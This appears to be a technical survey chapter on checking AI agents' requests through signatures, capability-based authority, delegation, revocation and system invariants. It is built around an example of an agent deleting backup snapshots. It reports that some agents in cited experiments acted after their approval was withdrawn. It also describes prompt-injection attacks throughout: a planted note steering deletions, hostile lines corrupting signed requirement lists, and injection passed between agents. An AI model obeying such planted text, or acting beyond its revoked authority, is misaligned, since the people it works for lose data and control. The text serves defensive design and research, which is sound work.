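In the storage example, M's request arrives at second 1001 and passes all six steps. Assume that it also passes the checks of authority and invariants, and that the storage service deletes snap-17. An attacker who can read and alter messages on the way could try the following:

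| Message | Step that rejects it |
|---|---|
| The same message again at second 1010 | 6: the verifier has already recorded n-41 |
| The same message again at second 1040 | 5: the request expired at second 1030 |
| The original request, with the target changed to snap-18 | 3: the digest no longer matches the signature |
| The original request, sent to a second verifier | 4: the request names verifier-1 |
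| A new request in M's name, signed with another agent's key | 3: the signature does not match M's public key |

The first two are replays, and every byte in them is genuine. Deleting snap-17 a second time can do harm because the backup service might have reused the name for a new backup. The replay would then delete that backup, although M never sent a request to delete it.

### When a badge is enough

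If M and the verifier run on the same seL4 machine, a signature adds little. The kernel's badge already identifies the capability M used, no other program can alter the message, and no relay can store and resend it. Anyone who could forge a badge would control the kernel and could probably read M's key. So the verifier can skip the key lookup and signature check. It still has to parse the request strictly, and a nonce still helps it recognize accidental repeats.

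Signatures also do not reliably identify which of several sub-agents behind one badge sent a request, unless something keeps their keys apart. Sub-agents in one program share its memory, so each could use the others' keys. A separate key service would not help, because it would receive the same badge from all of them. It is better to run each sub-agent as its own program with its own badge.

A kernel's badge means nothing on another machine, so a verifier that serves agents on several machines needs cryptographic evidence of the sender. Mutual TLS provides some of this evidence by making both ends of a connection prove their identity, and it protects the messages between them. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection ends at each hop. If a proposal passes through a relay or waits in a queue, the intermediary can change it and send it on over a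 secure connection. A signature made by the original sender, by contrast, stays with the message.

The other reason to sign requests, even on one machine, is so that they can be audited later. A log entry about a badge is only as trustworthy as the program that wrote it, whereas an outside auditor can check a signature with the public key. This requires a true signature rather than a message authentication code such as HMAC, which uses one shared key to make and check codes, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. Signatures do not reveal missing entries, so the log also needs a safeguard such as *Faramesh*'s chain, in which each record includes the hash of the previous record.

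### CONTINUITY and requests that change on the way

One signature is enough if the request stays the same from the agent to the trusted core, but intermediate services often have to change it. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to a merchant known by an alias. A gateway approves the payment, and an adapter then replaces the alias with a bank account. A compromised adapter can insert an attacker's account and sign the result. The signature is valid, but it shows only that the adapter produced this version of the request.

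A divided verifier has the same weakness, because its first component might convert "snap-17" into the storage service's internal number, which M's signature does not cover.

In CONTINUITY, each component puts the request in a new signed envelope containing the action, its security context, the producer's identity and a sequence number. The component also signs a receipt with the hashes of the envelopes it received and produced and a list of the fields it changed. The verifier compares the two envelopes itself. It accepts a changed destination only if a trusted directory has signed a statement that the alias maps to the new address. Each key is valid for only one role, so the adapter's key cannot start a chain or sign for the directory. The chain must begin with a grant that comes from a separate issuer and limits what the task may do.

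Zheng and Yang assume that the attacker controls the model's proposals and all outside content, can sign with the key of a compromised intermediate component, and can reorder, replace and replay messages. They also assume that the attacker cannot forge signatures, alter the verifier or the services that carry out actions, or bypass the operating system's isolation of these trusted parts. The guarantee fails if an attacker obtains a grant issuer's key.

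The prototype is a Python program, not a microkernel service. Zheng and Yang tested it with 2,560 attacks, made up of 20 variants of 32 kinds of fault in each of four fields of work. None caused a harmful effect. The system let all 700 legitimate tasks through and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval.

The comparisons with weaker configurations are more informative about signatures. One configuration combined a policy check at the gateway with approval of the exact final action but did not verify the link between the two, and it let 65.6 per cent of the attacks through. Another approved the exact final action without checking its history and let 81.3 per cent through.

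These figures do not estimate real-world risk. Zheng and Yang, who founded the company ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the defence, and they say that the zero is not a failure rate. They used no language model and simulated all effects in memory. The median time to verify a chain was 4.21 milliseconds, and a chain with 20 handoffs took up about 49 KiB. M's deletion has a simpler remedy on one machine, where the component that decides can itself check M's signature and convert the name.

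### A key that software cannot read

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, keep the private key in a hardware keystore, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) found in many computers. The device generates the key and signs with it internally, so the host computer receives only the signature. Their agents sign documents and code changes, so signing is itself the action to control, whereas a key service for proposals would sign requests for other actions. In both cases, the device is another confused deputy because it cannot distinguish a request that the user wants from one that an attacker has injected.

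Five layers address this:

- **Registration** gives the agent and the keystore known identities and sets a limit on the tools the agent may use.
- **A session** starts with a single-use key and produces an encrypted token. The token contains the agent's identity, the user's exact words, a quota and an expiry time. In the tests, a session allowed 15 signatures and lasted 300 seconds.
- **Fixed rules** check the quota and the permitted tools. If the user has approved a specific document, its hash is on record before the agent reads anything from outside, and the keystore will sign nothing else.
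- **A second language model** judges whether the request fits the user's words.
- **The hardware** signs.

Sambrook and Sovio ran 144 attacks on agents driven by three models. Without the protective layers, 18.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and with them none did. The effect of the keystore can be worked out from the published percentages. In 108 of the unprotected runs, the key was in an emulated keystore, and the attacker still obtained an unwanted signature in 18 of them. In the other 36, the key was an ordinary file, and 8 attacks extracted it. Moving the key into hardware therefore prevents an attacker from extracting it, but not from obtaining unwanted signatures.

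Comparing hashes stopped the misuse, but it works only if the user knows the exact document in advance. M's user asked for free space without choosing a snapshot, so there would be no hash to compare. For such tasks, the design has a person approve every signature. The second model is a weak substitute. It blocked every attempt to swap in a file with an unrelated name, but none of the 60 attempts that used a name similar to the expected one.

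Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the session layer directly. They tried four attacks 20 times each (reusing a single-use key, altering the token, replacing the user's words and exceeding the quota), and all 80 attempts failed. However, signing was much slower on the hardware TPM, where one signature took about 341 milliseconds, compared with about 1 millisecond in the emulator. When 20 agents signed at once on the TPM, 67 of 100 calls failed, mostly because sessions expired while the agents waited. M's 30-second limit would be too short on such a device if the key service set the expiry before joining the queue.

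### Authentic requests with the wrong content

All of these mechanisms begin after the request has been chosen. If injected text causes M's model to request the deletion of snap-17 when deleting the cache would have been enough, the runtime signs the request, which then passes all six steps.

Chen and colleagues measured this problem in a chain of agents. One agent reads a user's request and lists the mandatory requirements, each with a quotation and a testable condition. Ordinary code signs the list. Other agents then work out a decision, and code checks the signature and tests the decision against the list. The 48 main tasks are artificial problems on topics such as access rights and payments, so a program can score every answer exactly.

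When an intermediary altered a requirement in an unsigned list, the small model Qwen3-8B made a decision that broke the user's requirements in 79.2 per cent of runs. With a signed list it never did, because the system detected the change, rejected the list and stopped. The model also completed none of these tasks, since a signature cannot restore the original list.

In another test, the researchers added one hostile line to the text that the first agent read before making the list. The table shows what share of the runs with a signed list ended in a decision against the user's requirements.

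| Model | No attack | Hostile line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna (12 tasks only) | 8.3% | 75.0% |

Every bad decision under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. The signatures were valid under HMAC, which the original runs used, and when the researchers re-signed the stored lists with Ed25519, a common signature scheme, all 129 lists from the attack runs passed verification again. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct list to sign, it made no bad decisions in 240 runs, including those with other attacks. Small models and artificial tasks may exaggerate the rates, but a better model would not change what the signature covers.

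Chen and colleagues also tried fixed checks before signing, such as whether the list covers every sentence in the request that contains a word like "must". In the recorded runs of the three main models, these checks stopped all the bad decisions under the hostile line, but they also refused 45.8 per cent of the harmless requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2 per cent for gemma-4-12b. The researchers took some of the words to look for from the attacks themselves, so an attacker who phrased the line differently might get past the checks.

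## Checking the sender's authority

A valid signature shows only that agent M sent a request. The verifier checks M's capabilities to decide whether M may cause the action.

### The authority rule

In a request (s, o, x, a), sender s asks for operation o on object x with arguments a. Let caps(s) be the set of capabilities that s holds. Each capability c refers to one object and lists the operations and argument values it permits. The request passes only if caps(s) contains a capability c for which

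```
object(c) = x   and   o ∈ operations(c)   and   a ∈ arguments(c)
```

If no capability fits, the verifier denies the request.

The same capability has to satisfy all three conditions. Suppose M holds one capability to delete snap-17 and another to read the audit log. A verifier that tested each field separately would let M delete the log, because one capability permits deletion and the other refers to the log. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same mistake with approvals for changing a support ticket. One approval is still valid but covers an old version of the ticket. Another covers the current version, but its owner has withdrawn it. A check that tests validity and version separately would allow the change, even though no valid approval covers the current version.

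Agent frameworks tend to omit the condition on arguments. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks the argument values against a policy. An agent that is allowed to change a payout account can therefore enter any well-formed account number. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain changed the payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, denied the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

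ScopeGate also shows how easily such a check can go wrong. An early version accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number") because a simple comparison with the spending limit did not catch it. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, which included look-alike characters and misspelled tool names. A language model that was told the reason for each denial then made 40 more attempts, and ScopeGate denied all 29 that were unauthorized, though a more persistent attacker might get through.

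### User, agent and task

M acts for a user, as a particular kind of agent, on a particular task. Each of these sets a limit, and M's effective authority is what all three allow:

```
authority(M) = authority(user) ∩ authority(agent) ∩ authority(task)
```

In the storage example, the limits could be as follows:

| Limit | What it lets M delete |
|---|---|
| User | Everything on this volume and on a second volume |
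| Agent | Snapshots and caches on any volume |
| Task | Anything on this volume |
| All three together | snap-17, snap-18 and the cache |

The user could delete the audit log directly, but M cannot do it on the user's behalf. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, follows the same principle. A process can take an action only if both its capabilities and the limits on its task allow it, and a broad task description does not give the process new capabilities.

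Instructions in a prompt do not set any of these limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model acting as a research analyst that can still write a valid order to a broker.

### Testing M's authority and not the verifier's

The verifier's own capability for the storage service covers the whole volume, so the verifier could become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. If it relied on the storage service to check whether the caller may delete the object, the service would check the verifier's authority instead of the caller's and approve every deletion.

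To avoid this, the verifier keeps a table of capabilities for each agent. It uses the badge or the verified signature to find M's table and applies the rule only to that table. The table is in the verifier's private memory, so M cannot add an entry.

The design can also limit the damage from a programming error after the check. If the storage service issues a separate endpoint capability for each object, each entry in M's table can point to the capability for its object. The verifier would use only that capability to forward a request from M. None of M's entries points to the audit log, so a mix-up between objects could not send a request there. This would not help if an attacker took over the verifier.

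### Text planted in a file

Suppose M searches the volume for large files and opens a note in the cache, where an attacker has written that the standard way to free space is to delete the audit log. The model treats this as an instruction, and the runtime signs a proposal with the operation `delete` and the target `audit-log`.

The signature is valid, so the verifier checks M's table. The table permits M to delete snap-17, snap-18 and the cache, but has no entry for the log. The verifier therefore denies the proposal, and the state remains at version 7. The verifier did not have to read the note or recognize the attack, so a more persuasive note would have led to the same denial.

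Suppose the note claims that snap-18, the newer backup, is damaged and should be deleted first. Without that claim, M would have deleted the cache and snap-17 to free 65 GB. Deleting the cache and snap-18 frees the same amount. M has authority for both deletions, and payroll still has one backup, so the attacker can get the newer one deleted without breaking a rule.

The attack works because the user asked for free space and left the choice of objects to M. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt injection succeeds much more often when the user's request leaves the action open. A verifier could reduce the risk by also checking where a request's values came from. The aim, as stated in *TraceGrant* (2026), is that outside data may supply values the task needs, but the authority for an effect must come from the user's request.

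### KAIJU: a limit on impact

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe an "executive kernel" for agents, which is ordinary software and not an operating-system kernel. A model plans the tool calls, and a gate in compiled code tests each one before it runs. The gate allows tool t with parameters p for user u only if

```
t ∈ S
I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c_s)
C(t, p, u) = allow
```

S is the scope, the policy's list of permitted tools. The tool's author defines I, the impact of the call, as 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The caller who starts the task sets σ, the highest impact the task may have, and the policy can set a lower cap c_s for a single tool. C is clearance, a decision by an external service with information about the particular resources. If that service does not respond, the gate refuses the call. The model does not control any of these values.

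In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file in a task with a limit of 1. Deletion has an impact of 2, so the gate stops it. M's task would need a limit of 2, because M has to delete something. Deleting the audit log and deleting the snapshots would then both pass the impact test, unless the tool's author had distinguished between them. The clearance check would have to distinguish them instead, and in the harder case it would approve deleting snap-18.

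Guerin and Guerin argue that an attacker who compromises one variable does not defeat the whole gate. This is true of a read-only task, where the impact limit still blocks every deletion. For M, however, an attacker who controlled the clearance service could have the audit log deleted.

The evaluation does not show how much protection the gate provides, because it includes no attacks. One part mainly measures speed on 40 queries. The other uses 127 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, of which KAIJU answered 15.7 per cent correctly and a conventional agent loop 12.6 per cent. Both ran behind the same gate, so the difference comes from how they planned and scheduled their work. The paper states that nobody has formally verified the gate's safety properties.

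### AgentCap: a token for each call

*AgentCap* checks more of the circumstances of a call. Its policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier behaviour.
- The policy's catalogue contains the requested capability.
- Protected arguments have an acceptable source.
- The policy permits the purpose that the model declares.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
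- The agent holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps, such as reading an account balance before a payment.
- The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others in the same session.

The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and sets an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. In the paper's example policy, a token for a bank transfer lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. The gateway checks that the token has a valid signature, has not expired or been revoked, has calls remaining, and matches the agent and the call. The declared purpose is weak evidence, because an attacker who can influence the model can also influence the purpose it declares.

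The condition on arguments does more to stop injected instructions. The policy's author marks certain arguments as protected and labels data sources as trusted or untrusted. The engine blocks a payment to an account number that appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can proceed if the number also appears in the user's request.

This would not settle the harder case, in which the user never named a snapshot and M gets the names from the storage service's list. If the policy marks that list as untrusted, M cannot delete any snapshot. If the policy marks it as trusted, snap-18 has an acceptable source, even though M chose it because of the planted note.

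The trust score also works badly for agents that learn from denials. It starts at 0.8 and loses 30 per cent of its value with each denial, so three denials in a row put an agent in the sandbox. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so a single denial rules payments out. Under the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. An honest agent could therefore lose its authority before it found an acceptable plan.

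The researchers tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel and office work, and 949 versions with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks, and the researchers built 51 harmless counterparts for them. The table gives each result without AgentCap, then with it.

| Test and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Loss on harmless tasks |
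|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions, but each figure comes from a single run with attacks that did not adapt to the defence. The researchers finalised the AgentDojo policies before the runs, but based them on the tool descriptions and the test's own user tasks. A company rarely has a complete list of its users' future tasks. Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on tools cannot prevent. The others used arguments that the policy did not protect or sources it did not label.

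### IntentCap: one source for each field

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, go further and assign every field of a request to one source. Their system, IntentCap, issues leases, which are short-lived capabilities for one operation within the current task. Only the source that owns a field may fill it:

| Source | What it may supply |
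|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, selected objects, permitted destinations, approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps that the procedure may include |
| Tool descriptions | The available calls and the credentials they use |
| Results during the task | Observed values, such as the text of a document |

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the result as an issue in the repository `org/proj`. Hidden text in one PDF contains an instruction to file the issue in `attacker/repo` instead. An untrusted language model proposes the lease and must identify the words in the user's request from which it copied the repository name. A deterministic checker refuses a lease for `attacker/repo` because that name does not appear in the request. The PDF may still supply text for the body of the issue. The same rule also catches the error if the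 agent accidentally mistakes a table heading for the repository name.

M's task fits IntentCap less easily because the user did not select a snapshot, and IntentCap does not let a storage listing or a planted note select one. The user would have to name a snapshot or authorize a choice from a group, such as "one payroll snapshot". With a group, M could still choose snap-18 because of the note. IntentCap therefore prevents the harder attack only if the user chooses the specific snapshot.

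The checker accepted none of the 3,746 unsafe events that the researchers replayed from four existing test collections, and it covered all 3,813 harmless reference actions in another test. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94 per cent. This supports keeping the sources separate, though the result is partly guaranteed, since many of the events are unsafe because a value came from the wrong source.

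Tests on replayed events also involve no live agent and no attacker who adapts. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured end-to-end attack success or the delay the checks add. The prototype can translate leases into rules for ActPlane, the Linux system described earlier, which Yusheng Zheng also helped develop, but it does not run on a microkernel.

### CaMeL: labels on data

In seL4, a capability belongs to a program and refers to an object. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, instead uses the word for labels on data values that record where each value came from and who may read it.

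In the design described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), one model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads untrusted data but cannot call privileged tools. As the program runs, an interpreter tracks which values depend on which others. Before each tool call, it checks the labels on the arguments against a policy. For example, the policy can forbid e-mailing private data to a recipient who isn't allowed to read it.

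The planted note could not add a deletion of the audit log, because the first model writes the program without seeing the note. In the harder case, the program might have the second model choose which snapshot to delete, and the note could influence that choice. The label would show that the snapshot's name depends on an untrusted file, so a policy could block the deletion. A rule that only tests M's authority could not do this. But if M has to read untrusted files to choose well, the policy would block good choices too.

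Reports differ on how much usefulness CaMeL loses. Guerin and Guerin write that it gives provable guarantees on 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67 per cent and argue that CaMeL treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They also point out that it trusts the user's first message, and that secrets can leak indirectly, for instance through how many times a program repeats a visible action.

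A system can also check a program before it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its actions in Scala, and the compiler rejects code that uses a capability it should not have or passes classified data to an outside channel. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without this protection, the weaker model leaked a secret in 8 of 11 trials in which the user's own prompt was malicious. The method protects secrets well, but a program that deletes snap-18 with a valid capability would still compile.

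### Delegation to sub-agents

If M starts sub-agent N to clear the cache, N needs authority for that deletion but not for the snapshots. Attenuation means passing on a capability with fewer rights than one holds, never more. *AgentCap* writes the condition for a parent's token and a child's token as

```
a' = a,   r' = r,   b' ≤ b,   e' ≤ e,   d' < d
```

The child's token (marked with a prime) keeps the parent's action a and resource r. Its budget b and expiry time e cannot exceed the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth d must be smaller, so the chain has to end. Each agent that delegates signs its link, and the gateway checks every link back to the original token from the policy engine. In the researchers' small tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in another session.

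Under this formula, M could not turn a token for "all snapshots" into one for snap-17. *DelegateGuard* (2026) would permit this, because it allows a child grant to narrow any part of the parent's grant. The budget inequality also compares each child only with its parent. If M has a budget of one deletion and grants one each to N and another sub-agent, both grants satisfy the inequality, so the gateway would have to count their deletions together.

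Attenuation does not stop an agent that lacks a permission from asking one that has it to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of confused deputy. Suppose an archiving agent L has permission to delete old logs. Planted text could lead M to ask L to delete the audit log, and L could then submit a valid proposal in its own name. To prevent this, L would have to attach M's original request so that the verifier can test M's authority as well. But if L left it out, the verifier could not tell that the deletion was M's request.

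Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a related failure with three agents that each used CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database, and the second summarized them and asked the third to send the summary to a colleague. The summary still contained an instruction hidden in the database. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also e-mailed the applicants' data to an outside address. No agent violated its own rules, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed between agents.

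The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In the paper's tests with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL therefore adds little protection against these attacks, although the demonstration shows that the gap is real. It also completes fewer tasks, though the loss is smaller with more capable models.

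### Expiry and revocation

An expiry time limits how long a forgotten or stolen capability remains dangerous. If one verifier consults M's table for every proposal, the user can also revoke a capability before it expires by removing its entry, and M's next proposal for that object will fail.

Copies of the authority make revocation harder. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example with eight tool gateways, four of which retain withdrawn authority and can still change files and databases. Sub-agents can also hold copies. If agent M stops but its sub-agent N keeps running, the grants N received from M should end too. *AgentCap* handles this by checking every link in the delegation chain for revocation each time an agent uses a token.

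Yet N might also hold a grant from the backup service. *VERA* (2026) requires that an agent remain active if it has another valid source of authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds that the system must record which source supports each piece of work. Otherwise, work that N began under M's grant could continue under the backup service's grant, even though the backup service never authorized that work.

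### A revocation during a request

A revocation can also arrive between the check and the action it approves. Suppose the verifier approves M's deletion of snap-17 at second 1001, the user revokes M's authority at second 1002, and the storage service deletes the snapshot at second 1003. The check was correct when the verifier made it, but M no longer had authority when the service deleted the snapshot.

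Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a service to check the sender's current authority and make the change in one indivisible step. If one service manages approvals and another makes the change, the first can issue a reservation for that exact change, which the second uses up in making it. The reservation can remain valid after the authority is revoked. If it lasts for time τ and each clock may be wrong by ε, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. For a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 32 seconds.

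In the storage example, the verifier could forward each revocation to the storage service and confirm it only after the service has finished or refused all of M's outstanding deletions. The user would then learn whether the revocation saved snap-17.

Agents do not reliably notice when an approval no longer holds. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, an owner withdrew an approval, or changed a fact on which it depended, while an agent was working. The agent's prompt included an instruction to act only while the approval held. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without authority when it received no signal of the change, and one when it received a notice. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 26 tasks without a signal and 15 with a notice, mostly because it had sent its request before the notice could arrive. Services that checked authority at the moment of carrying out a request let no unauthorized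 requests through, which follows from their design.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request that another service has already accepted. If that service then fails to answer in time, nobody knows whether it carried out the request, even if a second attempt is blocked.

Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at each service to reject any effect that arrives after its authority has been withdrawn. Their system reports whether a path to an effect remains, or that this is unknown, and never counts a missing response as success. In their tests, which used no real outside services, executions that only cancelled a task or withdrew its authority centrally still accepted late effects, while those that also set up the barrier rejected them.

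### Who writes the policy

The authority rule is only as good as the table it relies on, which somebody has to fill in. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, even if a person loads it before the task begins. Otherwise, text that corrupts a request could also corrupt the limits on it. IntentCap is less strict and lets a model propose leases, because the checker keeps them within the user's limits. A manipulated model can make a lease too narrow to be useful, but should not be able to exceed those limits.

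Models do not seem to be good at setting permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites findings that coding agents often leave out permissions they need and include others they don't, and that models tend to give sub-agents too much access. *AgentCap* directly compares its system with Progent, in which the model doing each task also writes its policy. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04 per cent of harmless AgentDojo tasks, while AgentCap completed 78.35 per cent with policies written by people. Many of Progent's rules blocked legitimate values that the model had not expected.

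Policies written by people have their own problems. Tallam and Miller warn that an organization with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. *AgentCap* includes a program that searches a policy for conflicts before use. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the rules required another step before deletion and also forbade combining the two. Such a program can find contradictions and dangerous combinations, but it cannot detect that the author meant to exclude the audit log.

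A policy that is too broad can go unnoticed until an attack. If an administrator had saved time by letting M delete "any file on the volume", the proposal to delete the audit log would pass the signature and authority checks. The example's only invariant protects payroll's backups, so the verifier would forward the deletion to the storage service.

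## Checking invariants that hold for the whole system

The authority check alone would let M delete both payroll snapshots. To prevent this, the verifier has to predict how each action would change the state of the whole system.

### States, transitions and inductive invariants

A state describes everything the rules depend on. In the storage example, it lists the existing snapshots, the other objects on the volume and the version number. A transition is the change an action makes, and step(s, a) is the state that results from action a in state s. I(s) means that the invariant I holds in state s. In this example, the invariant is that payroll has at least one backup.

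Agents can propose actions in endless combinations, so nobody can test every sequence. A proof looks at a single action instead. The invariant is inductive if, for every state s and every action a:

```
if I(s) holds and the verifier allows a in s, then I(step(s, a)) holds
```

If the invariant also holds at the start, then by induction it holds after any number of allowed actions. Denied actions change nothing, so they cannot break it.

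*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a guard that checks an agent's actions. The paper assumes that the model is hostile and knows every rule. The guard translates an action into a logical formula and combines it with the current state and the safety rules. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, then tests whether the action, state and rules are compatible. If they are not, the guard blocks the action.

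Checking compatibility is enough only if the state and the action determine every value, as Wu and colleagues intend. Suppose the rule required one readable backup and the record did not show whether snap-18 was readable. Deleting snap-17 would be compatible with the rule, because snap-18 might be readable. A guard with incomplete records should allow an action only if it can establish that the action cannot break the rule.

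A condition can also hold in every reachable state without being inductive. Suppose nobody may delete snap-18, but M may delete snap-17 at any time. Payroll then always has a backup, but the induction has to cover every state that satisfies the condition, including one that contains only snap-17. In that state, M's deletion would leave payroll with no backup. The designer has to prove a stronger condition, such as "snap-18 exists", which every permitted action preserves and which implies the original rule.

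If a system has few enough states, a program can check them all. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models an agent's actions, budget and obligations as a system with 273 reachable states and checks five invariants in each, including that no tool call runs without a capability. The checker also caught five deliberately broken versions of the model and gave the shortest sequence of actions that led to each violation. This method is a form of model checking, the basis of most of the automated verification covered in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). The designer doesn't have to find a stronger condition, but the number of states grows quickly. Each snapshot either exists or doesn't, so 40 snapshots give about a trillion combinations.

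### Limits on state, order, totals and information flow

The backup rule constrains the state directly. Other rules concern past events, but the verifier can check them the same way if the state records the relevant events.

| Limit on | Example | What the state has to record |
|---|---|---|
| State | Payroll keeps at least one backup | Which backups exist |
| Order of actions | Nobody publishes a software vulnerability before its fix is out | Whether the fix is out |
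| Totals | All agents together spend at most $100,000 | The amount spent so far |
| Information flow | Data from a confidential file does not leave the machine | How sensitive the data in each file is |

The examples for order and totals come from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, which makes exceptions to the disclosure rule, such as when the vulnerability is already public. The paper looks for invariants in an organization's written policies and in the preconditions of each step in its work. An expert can then follow one case from start to finish and look for a change that should be impossible but that no rule blocks.

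Totals matter because an agent can get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, agents tried to move a large sum in several transfers, each below the threshold, so checking each transfer by itself would allow them all. The guard, which also tracked the state, stopped every attempt without blocking any legitimate transfers. The logical check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The researchers present these tests as illustrations, not as a statistical measure of security.

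A checker can enforce the order of actions by recording the current step of a procedure in its state. *Soteria* (2026), for instance, blocks any tool call that is not allowed at the current step of a verified plan. Tracking information flow requires the most complex record, because data can move through many files before it leaves the machine.

### The race between two agents

Suppose a second agent, R, is also clearing space on the volume and may delete snap-18. M and R submit their proposals at almost the same time.

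| Event | Backups the check predicts | Backups on the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks M's deletion of snap-17 at version 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Verifier checks R's deletion of snap-18 at version 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Storage service deletes snap-17; version becomes 8 | | 1 |
| Storage service deletes snap-18; version becomes 9 | | 0 |

Both checks were correct for version 7, but the inductive condition covers an action only if it takes effect in the state in which the verifier allowed it. R's deletion took effect at version 8, where the verifier would have denied it.

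This is the write skew mentioned earlier. It can happen even though a single verifier sees the whole state, because the verifier may check R's proposal before M's deletion has changed the record. Locking each snapshot during its deletion would not prevent this, because the two agents delete different snapshots. Just before an action runs, the system has to reject its approval if the approval's version number is out of date. *Agent libOS* similarly rechecks state-dependent conditions at that point.

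*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes a similar error in health insurance. An Arizona programme covers up to three definitive drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, but only one in seven days after a relapse. In the paper's example, a patient has a negative definitive test on 23 March, and a simpler test on 26 March detects opioids. The programme will not pay for another definitive test on 26 March, but a billing agent that still has the old abstinence record would approve it.

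The paper prevents such errors by letting only the component that decides on proposals change the global state. It proves that the invariants hold in every reachable state, whatever the agents propose and even if the domain-specific code is faulty. This guarantee does not cover badly written invariants, and the threat model allows a person in charge to commit a change that breaks an invariant.

### Tether: running the command on trial

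A verifier can easily compute the effect of "delete snap-17", because the request names one operation and one object. Most agents today run shell commands, and a command that starts a Python script could do almost anything. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a working system for Linux that deals with this by running each command on trial:

1. The agent proposes a shell command.
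2. Tether runs it on a temporary layer above the file system, so that changes do not reach the real files. A local proxy holds back outgoing network requests.
3. A component called Isolate records the command's system calls and translates them into a sequence of abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
4. A monitor tests each abstract action against the policy and the stored state.
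5. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The stored state has three parts: a label T for the data in the agent's working memory, the agent's privilege level, and a label σ(r) for each file or network address r. In the policy that the researchers tested, a label combines a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) with an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted). Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main updates are

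```
read r:        T    becomes max(T, σ(r))
write to r:    σ(r) becomes max(σ(r), T)
copy r to d:   σ(d) becomes σ(r)
```

where max takes the more restrictive value of each level. Copying a file does not change T, because the data does not pass through the agent's working memory.

A rule in the policy language names an abstract action, a condition and a decision. This simplified rule allows uploads of public files only:

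```
on uploadNet(src, dest)
if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
then allow else deny
```

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a public status report to GitHub, which the rule allows. It then copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and the report's label becomes Sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether denies it.

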